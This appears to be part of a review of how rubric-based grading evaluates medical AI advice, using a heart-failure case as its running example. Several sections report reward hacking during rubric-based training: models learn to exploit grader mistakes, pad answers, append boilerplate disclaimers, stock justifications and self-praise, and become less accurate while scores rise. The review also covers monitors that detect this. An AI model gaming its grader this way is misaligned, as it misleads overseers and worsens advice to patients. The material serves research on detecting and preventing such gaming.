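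The team worked from a list of 13 types of error, which clinicians had helped to revise. Two language models first judged which types could plausibly occur in a given answer, and the team used only those that both selected. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserted the error. A program checked that the edit was small. A dosage error, for example, could replace no more than six tokens (words or parts of words). A further model checked that the intended error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally. If a version failed these checks, the team tried once more and discarded it if it failed again.

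In most pairs, the error made no difference to the score:

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Error lowered the score | Same score | Error raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

These detection rates are probably too high. When the team graded the HealthBench pairs again, 13% of them moved from one of the three outcomes to another, so some of the drops in score were due to chance. If every score increase was also due to chance, and chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, the rubrics caught only about 20% of the errors in HealthBench and 3% in HealthBench Professional. These estimates are rough because an error can also raise a score by meeting a criterion. For instance, sending a patient to hospital needlessly could meet a criterion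 that rewards urgent referral.

Using a different grader helped somewhat. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 scored the flawed answer lower in 30.8% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.8% and GLM 5.2 in 40.9%. But GLM 5.2 also scored the flawed answer higher in 17.2% of cases, nearly twice as often as the other two.

### Which errors escaped

To find out whether the errors mattered, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 of the HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers saw each pair, with the altered passage highlighted, and answered one question: "Could it change the diagnosis or management of the patient?" They answered yes in 80.3% of the reviews.

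The team also had three language models judge whether the rubric contained any case-specific criterion relevant to the error. For seven of the 13 types, the HealthBench results were:

| Inserted error | Lowered the score | Same score | Raised the score | Reviews that judged it could change care | Questions with no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 100% | 24% |
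| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 94.4% | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 100% | 72% |
| Unjustified confidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 66.7% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 100% | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 50.0% | 95% |

Dosage and threshold errors were among the least often detected, although every reviewer who saw one thought it could change the patient's care. A threshold error gives the right advice with the wrong cut-off, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. The exact percentages are uncertain because the reviewers saw only nine pairs of each type, and the highlighting may have made errors look more important. However, the mismatch between how rarely these errors were detected and how important reviewers thought they were is too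 large to be explained by these limitations alone.

The last column suggests why rubrics miss these errors. A physician writing a rubric for a patient with chest pain can easily foresee that an answer might not be urgent enough, but will find it much harder to predict which of its many numbers will be wrong.

### What more specific criteria changed

Farrow and colleagues tested the effect of specificity separately, with 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a set of medical questions. They graded each pair with three kinds of rubric. One was a list of 12 general criteria, such as whether the answer is medically accurate, which they used for every question. Another had about eight criteria written for the question but still fairly general. The most specific had about 29 criteria per question, and most of these named particular facts. To compare rubrics, the team calculated:

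discrimination = share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A rubric scores 1 if it always ranks the correct answer higher and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. With the general rubric, the score depended heavily on which model did the grading. Graders differed less as the criteria became more specific, because a grader given the fact to look for needs less knowledge of its own. Removing the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubric lowered its score on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%. These rubrics had an unusual advantage, since the system that generated them had access to the research summary behind each correct answer.

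The HealthBench results show the same pattern. Case-specific criteria had a discrimination of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the general consensus criteria. Longer rubrics did not help much, because although they produced fewer ties, the extra differences favoured the flawed answer almost as often as the original.

Even a criterion on the right subject may miss the error. For dosage errors, the team counted any criterion that referred to the drug as relevant, and these criteria had a discrimination of only 0.616. A criterion that awards points for recommending a drug will still be met when the dose is wrong.

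### What happens to a false reason

These results suggest that an answer usually won't lose points for a false reason if no criterion mentions it. Suppose the conversation showed that the woman's feet had swollen before she took diltiazem, and an answer claimed the opposite to justify less furosemide. The answer would still meet a criterion that asks for an explanation and one that awards points for stopping diltiazem. It would lose points only if a criterion covered the order of events, or if the grader noticed the contradiction while applying a general accuracy criterion.

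The experiment doesn't test this case directly, because most of the inserted errors changed the advice and not the reason for it. The closest test is the set of pairs with invented evidence, where the recommendation stayed the same and the inserting model added a fictional study, statistic or guideline to support it. HealthBench scores fell in 18.8% of these pairs and rose in 15.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Scores on the other two benchmarks also fell about as often as they rose.

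So the invented support usually did not lower the score, but on average it did not raise it either. Adding an impressive stock justification does not seem to raise a rubric score in general, but it does when the justification satisfies one of the rubric's criteria.

One remedy is to add a criterion that penalises invented evidence. Farrow and colleagues included one in a set of 13 penalties, one for each type of error. GPT-4.1 applied it to 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence and to only 1.1% of the same answers without it. It applied the penalties for wrong doses and wrong thresholds to only 30.8% and 16.7% of the answers with those errors.

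The 90.6% is misleading. The team replaced the fictional studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still classified 29 of the 30 as invented. In one case, it reasoned that a 2026 study had to be fictional because that year was in the future. It was also wrong about eight out of ten real studies from before 2024. The grader seems to have reacted largely to the presence of a specific citation, whether or not the study existed.

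Such a penalty could therefore punish justified departures. An answer that cites evidence newer than the guideline would be at high risk of losing points, while an answer with a stock justification would avoid the penalty because it cites nothing.

The team also used web searches to check claims in 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, and the team searched for evidence on each one. The system picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall. But it also found the original wording unsupported in 55.3% of the pairs. Some of those may have been real mistakes by o3, since nobody had verified the original answers. A search could confirm that diltiazem can cause swelling, but not when this woman's feet began to swell.

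### Polished answers that omit the required steps

Broad quality ratings can also reward a plan that reads well but leaves out much of what the patient needs. *RESPClinBench* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers in two ways, so the two sets of scores can be compared. The benchmark has 427 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, and 196 cases of lung nodules, each with a CT image. Respiratory physicians adapted the cases from real records, wrote reference answers and broke these down into separate actions, such as a particular follow-up test.

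An automated system calculated the percentage of these actions that each answer explicitly included. A model grader also rated each answer on six broad dimensions, including treatment, safety, and clarity and usability. Seven models produced 4,361 answers.

| | Lung nodules | COPD |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which the quality rating exceeded action coverage, out of 100 | 19.36 points | 32.45 points |
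| Answers with a gap of more than 30 points | 27.92% | 55.07% |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.221 | 0.092 |
| Highest-rated dimension, out of 5 | Clarity and usability, 4.17 | Clarity and usability, 4.39 |
| Lowest-rated dimension, out of 5 | Treatment plan, 3.64 | Non-drug treatment and health management, 3.75 |

The gaps alone prove little, because a rating of 80 and a coverage of 80% do not mean the same thing, and a lenient grader would produce a gap even if it ranked the answers perfectly. The weak correlations are better evidence. If the ratings depended mainly on whether an answer included the required actions, answers with more of those actions should have received clearly higher ratings, but in the COPD cases their ratings were barely higher.

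This doesn't show that the quality ratings were wrong and the checklist right. An answer that left out an action for a good reason would score lower on coverage, though a sensible grader might still rate it highly. But the physicians had chosen the actions for each patient, so most omissions were probably not justified. The study also did not compare either score with clinicians' own ratings of the answers.

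Bian and colleagues average the coverage score and the quality rating with equal weight, so each extra point of quality offsets a lost point of coverage. Fluent writing can therefore compensate for missing actions, although they argue that equal weighting prevents this. In practice, fluency seldom decided the result, since the final score correlated with coverage at over 0.9 in both sets of cases.

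Serious safety problems lowered the final score considerably, but other safety problems barely affected it. The system flagged a medication-safety risk in 26.93% of the COPD answers, and these answers scored only 3.51 points lower on average than the rest. An answer about the 87-year-old woman could similarly earn high ratings for a clear, well-organised plan that never mentions diltiazem.

Most of HealthBench's criteria are narrower than these six dimensions, so the study is most relevant to its broad criteria, such as whether an answer tailors its advice to the patient. A grader can mistake a considerate tone for tailoring more easily than it can confuse two drugs.

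### Confident tone, cited authority and invented references

The medical evidence on tone is limited, and the best of it comes from the same error-insertion experiment. To test unjustified confidence, the model that inserted the errors made answers sound more certain than the evidence allowed. If graders rewarded confidence, scores should have risen more often than they fell. In HealthBench, scores fell in 17.8% of cases and rose in 9.6%. In LiveMedBench, they fell in 9.3% and rose in 10.0%. None of the three benchmarks showed a difference clearly beyond chance. The results show little sign that graders rewarded false confidence, though they mostly failed to penalise it.

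Invented references produced the same pattern, and the human reviewers were divided about them. One answer attached a fictional registry of more than 15,000 cases to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, because the answer already explained the risks and benefits, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. The two reviewers agreed on only 22.2% of the pairs with invented evidence, so physicians who write criteria may also disagree about how heavily to penalise it.

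*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a broader review of medical studies, is less reassuring. It concludes that model graders often confuse surface features with substance, and warns against treating fluent medical language as clinical competence. One grader in medical education marked leniently until it was told to be stricter. The review also describes graders that invent flaws or misdescribe the answers they grade. It covers many kinds of grading, including open-ended ratings, so its conclusions may not apply equally to a rubric with narrow criteria.

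Outside medicine, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to solutions of mathematics problems and asked models to grade their correctness. It used seven techniques, including appeals to authority, flattery, pity and the claim that most people agree. GPT-4o was the most resistant model, yet it still gave scores up to 4.2% higher. This clearly shows bias, because the added language had no bearing on whether the mathematics was correct. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and a grader that scores overall correctness has more room to inflate a score than one that decides whether an answer names a drug.

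*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises studies that found similar weaknesses in earlier graders, which favoured long answers, attractive formatting, appeals to authority, and eloquent answers that were less accurate. These findings are a good reason to test current graders, but they do not show how often current graders make such errors.

*RubricRobustness* (Sharma, 2026) tests something closer to a stock justification. According to Farrow and colleagues' summary, negating sentences in an answer changed its HealthBench score strongly, while adding irrelevant material changed it far less. A general sentence about individual circumstances is often irrelevant in this sense, so it should change the score little under most rubrics but a lot under a rubric with a criterion that it satisfies.

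Broad criteria are still harder to grade consistently. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same flawed HealthBench answers, they agreed on 87.6% of verdicts for case-specific criteria but only 70.7% for the broader consensus criteria. Under a criterion such as "adapts its advice to the patient", one grader might accept a stock justification while another requires a fact about the patient.

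Asking the grader to explain its verdict would not solve this unless someone checks the explanation. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how graders judge whether documents are up to date, gives credit only when the grader flags a problem for the right reason, because a correct flag for a wrong reason is easy to obtain. It also describes work in which graders accepted claims that the cited passage did not support. Researchers could apply the same method to departures from guidelines by counting a "met" verdict as correct only if the grader's explanation names the deciding fact.

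### How far a length adjustment helps

If extra sentences aren't penalized, a model can add a stock justification to every answer in case a criterion rewards it. HealthBench Professional discourages this by adjusting scores for length, so a longer answer scores higher only if it earns enough extra points to offset the adjustment.

In *InclusionMed*, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) applied the adjustment to 22 models. Each model answered the 525 conversations eight times, for 4,200 grades per model. The collaboration adjusted each grade for length before averaging, and clipped only the final average to the reporting range. A long answer that earns few points can therefore lower the average more than an answer that scores zero.

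The adjustment penalizes padding but barely reduces the credit from a single stock sentence that meets a criterion. Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence lowers the score by half a percentage point. Twenty stock sentences that meet no criterion would lower it by 10 percentage points. But the stock sentence in the constructed rubric earns 3 of 25 points, or 12 percentage points, so it would still raise the score by 11.5 percentage points after the deduction. The gain could be much larger in HealthBench Professional because its rubrics are short.

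The length adjustment can even favour a stock justification over a real one. Saying that treatment depends on individual circumstances takes one sentence, while explaining that diltiazem caused the woman's swelling, that more furosemide would not relieve it and that her potassium is already low might take three. If the rubric gives points for any reason, both answers earn the same points, but the real explanation loses more points to the adjustment because it is longer. If the rubric gives no points for reasons, the best-scoring answer leaves the explanation out.

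Answer length may also matter less than one would expect. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained small models and tested them on the original HealthBench. Within each model's answers, the correlation between length and score stayed between -0.08 and 0.08, so length accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores. The answers were fairly short, with model averages between 1,157 and 1,700 characters in one set of tests, and the result might not hold for models that write several pages.

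Adjusted scores for current models still show a gap between communication and clinical judgement:

| Model | Treatment planning and implementation | Clinical decision-making | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3 | 63.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 | 62.9 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 | 52.8 | 64.4 |

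These are scores out of 100 on HealthBench Professional for the five models that ranked highest overall in *InclusionMed*. The ten highest-ranked models all did better on patient communication than on clinical decision-making. This pattern resembles the high ratings for clarity in the respiratory cases, but the two categories contain different questions, and the communication questions may be easier. Because the scores are already adjusted, readers cannot tell how many points each model lost for length. If a developer published raw and adjusted scores with the average answer length, readers could tell whether a model had gained points by giving better advice or by writing more.

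## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, software rewards a model's answers in proportion to their rubric scores and adjusts the model to earn more reward. Grading mistakes therefore change how the model answers later patients, which doesn't happen when researchers use the rubric only to test a model.

### How the training works

In each training step, the model writes several answers, often 16, to the same question. A grader judges each answer against the rubric, and software turns the verdicts on each answer into a single number, called the reward. The software then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

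Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical reward formula:

reward = (points of positive criteria met + points of negative criteria avoided) ÷ points of all criteria

Negative criteria count here at their size, so avoiding a 6-point penalty earns 6 points. HealthBench gives nothing for avoiding a fault and subtracts points for committing one. For any single rubric, though, the training reward is only a rescaled HealthBench score. If P is the sum of the positive points and N the sum of the penalties:

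reward = (P × HealthBench score + N) ÷ (P + N)

The rescaling has no effect under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for the group of answers to the same question, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours or discourages the answer.

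If the four answers about the 87-year-old woman with heart failure formed one group, the constructed rubric would give these results:

| Answer | HealthBench score | Training reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline plan | 72% | 77% | +0.79 |
| Guideline plan with stock sentence | 84% | 87% | +1.16 |
| Physician's plan with its reasons | 24% | 39% | −0.72 |
| Physician's plan with stock sentence only | 8% | 26% | −1.23 |

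Training would make the guideline plan with the stock sentence more likely and the justified departure less likely.

A model might also never write the physician's plan. Suppose all 16 answers followed the guideline and four included the stock sentence. That sentence would be the only difference between the answers, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify it, giving those four an advantage of +1.73 and the other twelve −0.58. A criterion that rewarded recognising the side effect would have no influence, because no answer met it.

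### Training with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested what happens when the grader makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by software rather than physicians.

One training run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

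Every 25 steps, the team used 300 test prompts to find criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not at the previous check. The team counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The true shares may be higher because the panel's rejection had to be unanimous.

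GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of criteria before training. A grader's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work as a source of reward, because training favours whatever earns points, including answers that happen to exploit the grader's mistakes. The rising share also reflects the end of real progress, since the panel's scores levelled off while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing. The problem also occurred in larger models. When the team repeated the weak-grader run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

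The team also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model scored 0.214 before training. Trained with the weak grader, it reached 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. Trained with the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Even training with the weak grader raised the model's final HealthBench score above where it started, although that score has the weaknesses of HealthBench's rubrics.

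### Credit for a claim without its reason

To find out how the graders went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had one language model describe each wrongly credited criterion and a second one sort the descriptions. The 53,447 cases came from the two medical runs and two similar runs on science questions. The examples here apply the three types of error to the woman with heart failure.

| Type of error | Share | What the grader does | Constructed example |
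|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepts part of a requirement that has several parts | The criterion requires stopping diltiazem and starting losartan, and the answer only stops diltiazem |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | The criterion requires less furosemide and the reason for it, and the answer only lowers the dose |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts a related or merely on-topic statement | The criterion requires naming diltiazem as the cause of the swelling, and the answer says that medicines can affect fluid balance |

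The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

In a "missing supporting element" error, a subtype of "implicit as explicit", the grader gives full credit to an answer that makes the main claim but leaves out the rationale, contrast or qualifier that the criterion requires. These errors made up 16.6% of the total. They matter for justified departures because a physician could write a criterion that rewards a lower dose of furosemide only with the right explanation, and a grader could still award the points for the lower dose alone.

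The 16.6% is a share of the errors, so it does not mean that graders overlook a missing reason in one case out of six. Multiplying it by the share of newly credited points that were credited wrongly gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If the proportions were the same in every run, about 3% of newly credited points would involve a missing supporting element with the strong grader, and 6% to 11% with the weak one.

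In another 21.1% of cases, the grader checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. A stock justification that mentions individual circumstances could therefore earn credit even when the criterion requires a fact about the patient.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A better grader reduces these errors, but it cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 medical prompts to compare the original model with the one trained with the strong grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged the answers by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without one.

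The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where physicians had written the rubrics:

| Quality | Medical prompts: original | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
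| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, and their average length on the medical prompts rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The effect was milder on HealthBench. Among the 718 conversations without a tie, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model in 68%, while judges without it preferred the original model in 57%.

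Part of this preference came from the instructions for the judges without a rubric, who had to rate conciseness and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favoured the original model's shorter answers. No clinicians compared the answers, so it is uncertain whether they would have preferred the original model as often.

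#### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which check that an answer is free of errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Absence-based criteria probably carry less weight because mistakes are hard to foresee, which is also the likely reason rubrics miss inserted errors.

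During training, the share of presence-based points that answers earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based points fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, where answers earned 25.6% of the points before training and 60.4% afterwards. The team notes that a model can satisfy such criteria by appending boilerplate disclaimers. On HealthBench, where these criteria carry more than twice as much weight, the share rose from 45.4% to 56.2%.

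A model can add a disclaimer or a stock justification to any answer without more information about the patient. A disclaimer differs in that it gives no reason for the advice, but the rise in disclaimers is the closest available measurement of how such general sentences spread during training. Some of the added disclaimers may have been good advice, and the study did not separate these from boilerplate.

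The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of false claims was unrelated to presence-based scores, so these answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. To test the cause, researchers would have to change the balance of the criteria, retrain the model and compare the results.

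The team trained each configuration only once, so some differences between runs could be due to chance. The panel models may miss the same errors as the graders they checked. The study did not score departures from guidelines separately, so it cannot show whether the trained model made fewer justified departures or added more stock justifications.

### Planting a preference in the grader

In ordinary training, researchers can only guess which of a grader's biases a model has learned to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a known bias to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on HealthBench. One grader scored each answer by the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a particular feature unrelated to medical quality.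 The rubric score without the bonus showed how rewarding that feature affected the answers.

The team dated the start of exploitation to the step by which both the bonus had made the total reward visibly different from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Planted preference | Feature that earned the bonus | Step of onset | HealthBench score after training |
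|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 47.4 |
| Tone | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Wording | A stock closing phrase | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | A claim that the answer meets the user's needs | 460 | 36.1 |
| Format | A particular structure | Never emerged | Not reported |

The untrained model scored 42.8. Training with a planted preference for self-praise lowered its score, leaving it 11.3 points below the version trained without a planted preference.

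Wang and colleagues explain the differences in timing by how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. They divided the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a poor one did. The ratio was 1.02 for tone, 0.91 for wording and 0.57 for self-praise. When good answers already contain a feature, rewarding them also reinforces the feature, so it spreads even before the model learns from the bonus itself. The same order appeared on a second dataset and when the team changed the size of the bonus.

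A stock justification would probably spread early for the same reason. Careful medical answers often mention that treatment depends on the individual, so the sentence is probably at least as common in good answers as in poor ones. This is an inference, since the team did not plant such a sentence. The bonus the team used was also large, whereas the stock sentence is worth 0.12 of the maximum score in the constructed rubric and would earn nothing under many others. The results come from one small model, and a larger one might learn the same shortcuts at different speeds.

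Developers can look for a sentence that is spreading through a model's answers by comparing answers from different stages of training. A polite closing looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one. Wang and colleagues gave a language model agent the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, without saying which feature earned the bonus. The agent's best version dated all three HealthBench onsets to within seven steps. A simpler monitor, which judged sampled steps separately, detected none of them.

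### What this probably does to departures

None of these studies measured justified departures, so what follows is inference. The effect should depend on what the rubric says about the departure.

If the rubric assumes the standard recommendation, training will discourage departing from it, as it would in the constructed group of four answers. A model that loses points whenever it lowers the diuretic dose in a patient with swollen feet may learn to avoid doing so for patients outside the training data too, including those whose rubrics would have rewarded it.

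If the rubric rewards the departure together with its reason, grading errors create a different problem. A grader that overlooks missing reasons will give the lower furosemide dose the same score with or without the reason. The model could then learn to lower the dose without checking whether a drug caused the swelling, and some of its departures would be unjustified. A rubric that also rewards any mention of individual circumstances would encourage the model to add a stock justification.

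A stronger grader would more often notice when the reason for departing from a guideline is missing or too general. But it would also apply an unsuitable criterion more consistently, penalizing sound departures that a lenient grader might sometimes have let pass.

As with grading, discouraging every departure from guidelines can improve a model's advice overall if most of its departures are mistakes. But advice would get worse for the minority of patients for whom the standard recommendation is wrong, and the average score could rise anyway. Researchers could check for this by giving the model, before and after training, pairs of cases that differ only in the deciding fact, and counting how often its advice changes when it should.

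### Stopping early

Some of the damage comes late in training, so stopping sooner can help. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training grader's scores may keep rising after the damage begins. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect the resulting answers, and calculate how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing the rubric.

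In the weak-grader medical run, the gap was smallest at step 250, when the panel's scores also peaked. But the rubric is the standard for this measure, so if the rubric rewards more furosemide for the 87-year-old woman, a shrinking gap would mean that the model had learned that mistake more thoroughly.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a rubric harder to exploit by randomly removing some of its criteria at every training step. At least three criteria are always kept, and all 16 answers are scored on the remaining criteria, so a habit that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time.

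They trained models on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored their answers to the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench's hard subset. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Share of criteria dropped | Best score, out of 100 | Average score, steps 400 to 600 | Criteria that only the training grader accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
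| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |

Dropout barely changed the best score and mainly slowed the later decline. Without dropout, the best score came around step 240. A developer who stopped there would have done slightly better than the late average with dropout, but would have needed the stronger model's scores to know when to stop. The average was 27.7 when about 60% of the criteria were dropped and 27.0 when the criteria that best separated the answers were given extra weight, both below the result without dropout.

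The gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The team ran most settings once, but it trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with about half the criteria dropped. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and the single run with no criteria dropped averaged 23.2, so the apparent gain was 3 points in one run and none in the other.

A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together, so that the model is not still rewarded for the same habit through a near-duplicate. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by another 0.8 points. The 4-billion-parameter model had two runs of each kind, and block dropout scored 2.8 points higher in one comparison and 1.1 points lower in the other.

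With half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model met 44.0% of the context-awareness criteria at step 600, compared with 31.3% without dropout. The 4-billion-parameter model hardly improved, going from 34.0% to 34.5%. The larger model's gain might matter for unusual patients, because a model that takes more account of context should identify more reasons to depart from a guideline.

Dropout could also weaken the signal for a justified departure. Yang, Guo and colleagues show mathematically that dropout adds the most noise when an answer's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. They see this as a strength because many shortcuts exploit one criterion, but a justified departure's advantage may also depend on just one.

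If a physician added a criterion to the constructed rubric that gave 15 points for naming diltiazem as the cause of the swelling, the physician's plan with its reasons would beat the plain guideline plan by 21 points to 18. But if dropout left only three of the seven criteria, the physician's plan would win in 18 of the 35 possible selections and lose in the other 17, so training would receive almost no consistent signal about which plan is better. RubricHub's medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so the problem should be smaller there if several criteria support the departure.

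Dropout would do less to stop a stock sentence. If the answers in a group differ only in that sentence, removing its criterion leaves their scores tied, so the model learns nothing from them in that step. When the criterion returns, answers with the sentence get their full advantage again. Dropout would slow the sentence's spread but wouldn't train the model to avoid it.

### Reusable criteria

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the cost of writing a rubric for every conversation. The team, from the health technology company Optum AI, grouped similar physician-written criteria from HealthBench's tasks on health data and condensed them into 29 reusable ones. For each new conversation, a language model picks the relevant criteria, about 11.5 on average, and each carries the same weight.

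The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with these criteria as the reward and tested them against HealthBench's original physician-written rubrics. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on health data tasks, compared with 0.321 when a language model wrote the training criteria for each conversation and 0.278 with a single general instruction. Using all 29 criteria every time, instead of choosing the relevant ones, lowered the score to 0.051.

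The answers also became shorter, falling from an average of 683 tokens before training to 364 after, so training on rubrics doesn't have to produce the long answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found. A criterion that penalises redundant detail probably helped shorten them. The tasks may have helped too, since many ask for a concise clinical note.

Some of the improvement may come from prompting. During training, the selected criteria were in the model's prompt as well as its reward, and a model can score much higher simply because its prompt includes what the grader will check. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the untrained model earned about 25% of the available points on medical prompts, but 75% when its prompt included the rubric.

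Adding the selected criteria to the prompt also helped GPT-5, which the Health-SCORE team did not train. Its context-awareness score on health data tasks more than doubled, from 0.225 to 0.497, while its accuracy rose only from 0.644 to 0.686. One of the criteria is to ask for missing information, such as a patient's other drugs.

The 29 criteria are inconsistent in rewarding justified departures from guidelines. One requires the answer to identify contraindications and, if appropriate, recommend an alternative, which could reward replacing diltiazem. Another requires the answer to follow "the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition" and makes no exception for patients the guidelines do not suit. Under a third, the answer "should provide a combination therapy", which could reward adding drugs for a woman who already struggles with five.

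The criteria can also reward stock sentences. One requires only that the answer suggest consulting a healthcare provider. All the criteria count equally, so if this one were selected, the suggestion would earn as much as identifying a dangerous drug. With 11 or 12 criteria selected, each is worth about 9% of the maximum reward. The team warns that a model could learn templated phrasing and excessive disclaimers, and that shorter answers do not rule this out.

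## Rubric designs that separate a justified departure from an excuse

Stronger graders and rubric dropout can limit some shortcuts in training, but they don't change the criteria. If a rubric awards points for giving the 87-year-old woman more furosemide, its developer has to change the rubric, the cases or the standard behind the scores.

### Criteria that name the deciding fact

A conditional criterion gives credit for a decision only if the answer supports it with a particular fact about the patient. A physician could rewrite three lines of the constructed heart-failure rubric in this way and keep their points. The rewritten lines are in italics:

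| Criterion | Points | Guideline plan | Guideline plan with stock sentence | Physician's plan with its reasons | Physician's plan with stock sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Treats the weakened heart and fits the doses to her missed pills* | +8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| *Recognises diltiazem as a likely cause of the swelling and adjusts the diuretic* | +5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stops diltiazem | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
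| Deals with missed doses | +4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Says that advice depends on the individual | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Changes the diuretic without a reason from her record* | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| **Total out of 25** | | **5** | **8** | **25** | **2** |
| **Score** | | **20%** | **32%** | **100%** | **8%** |

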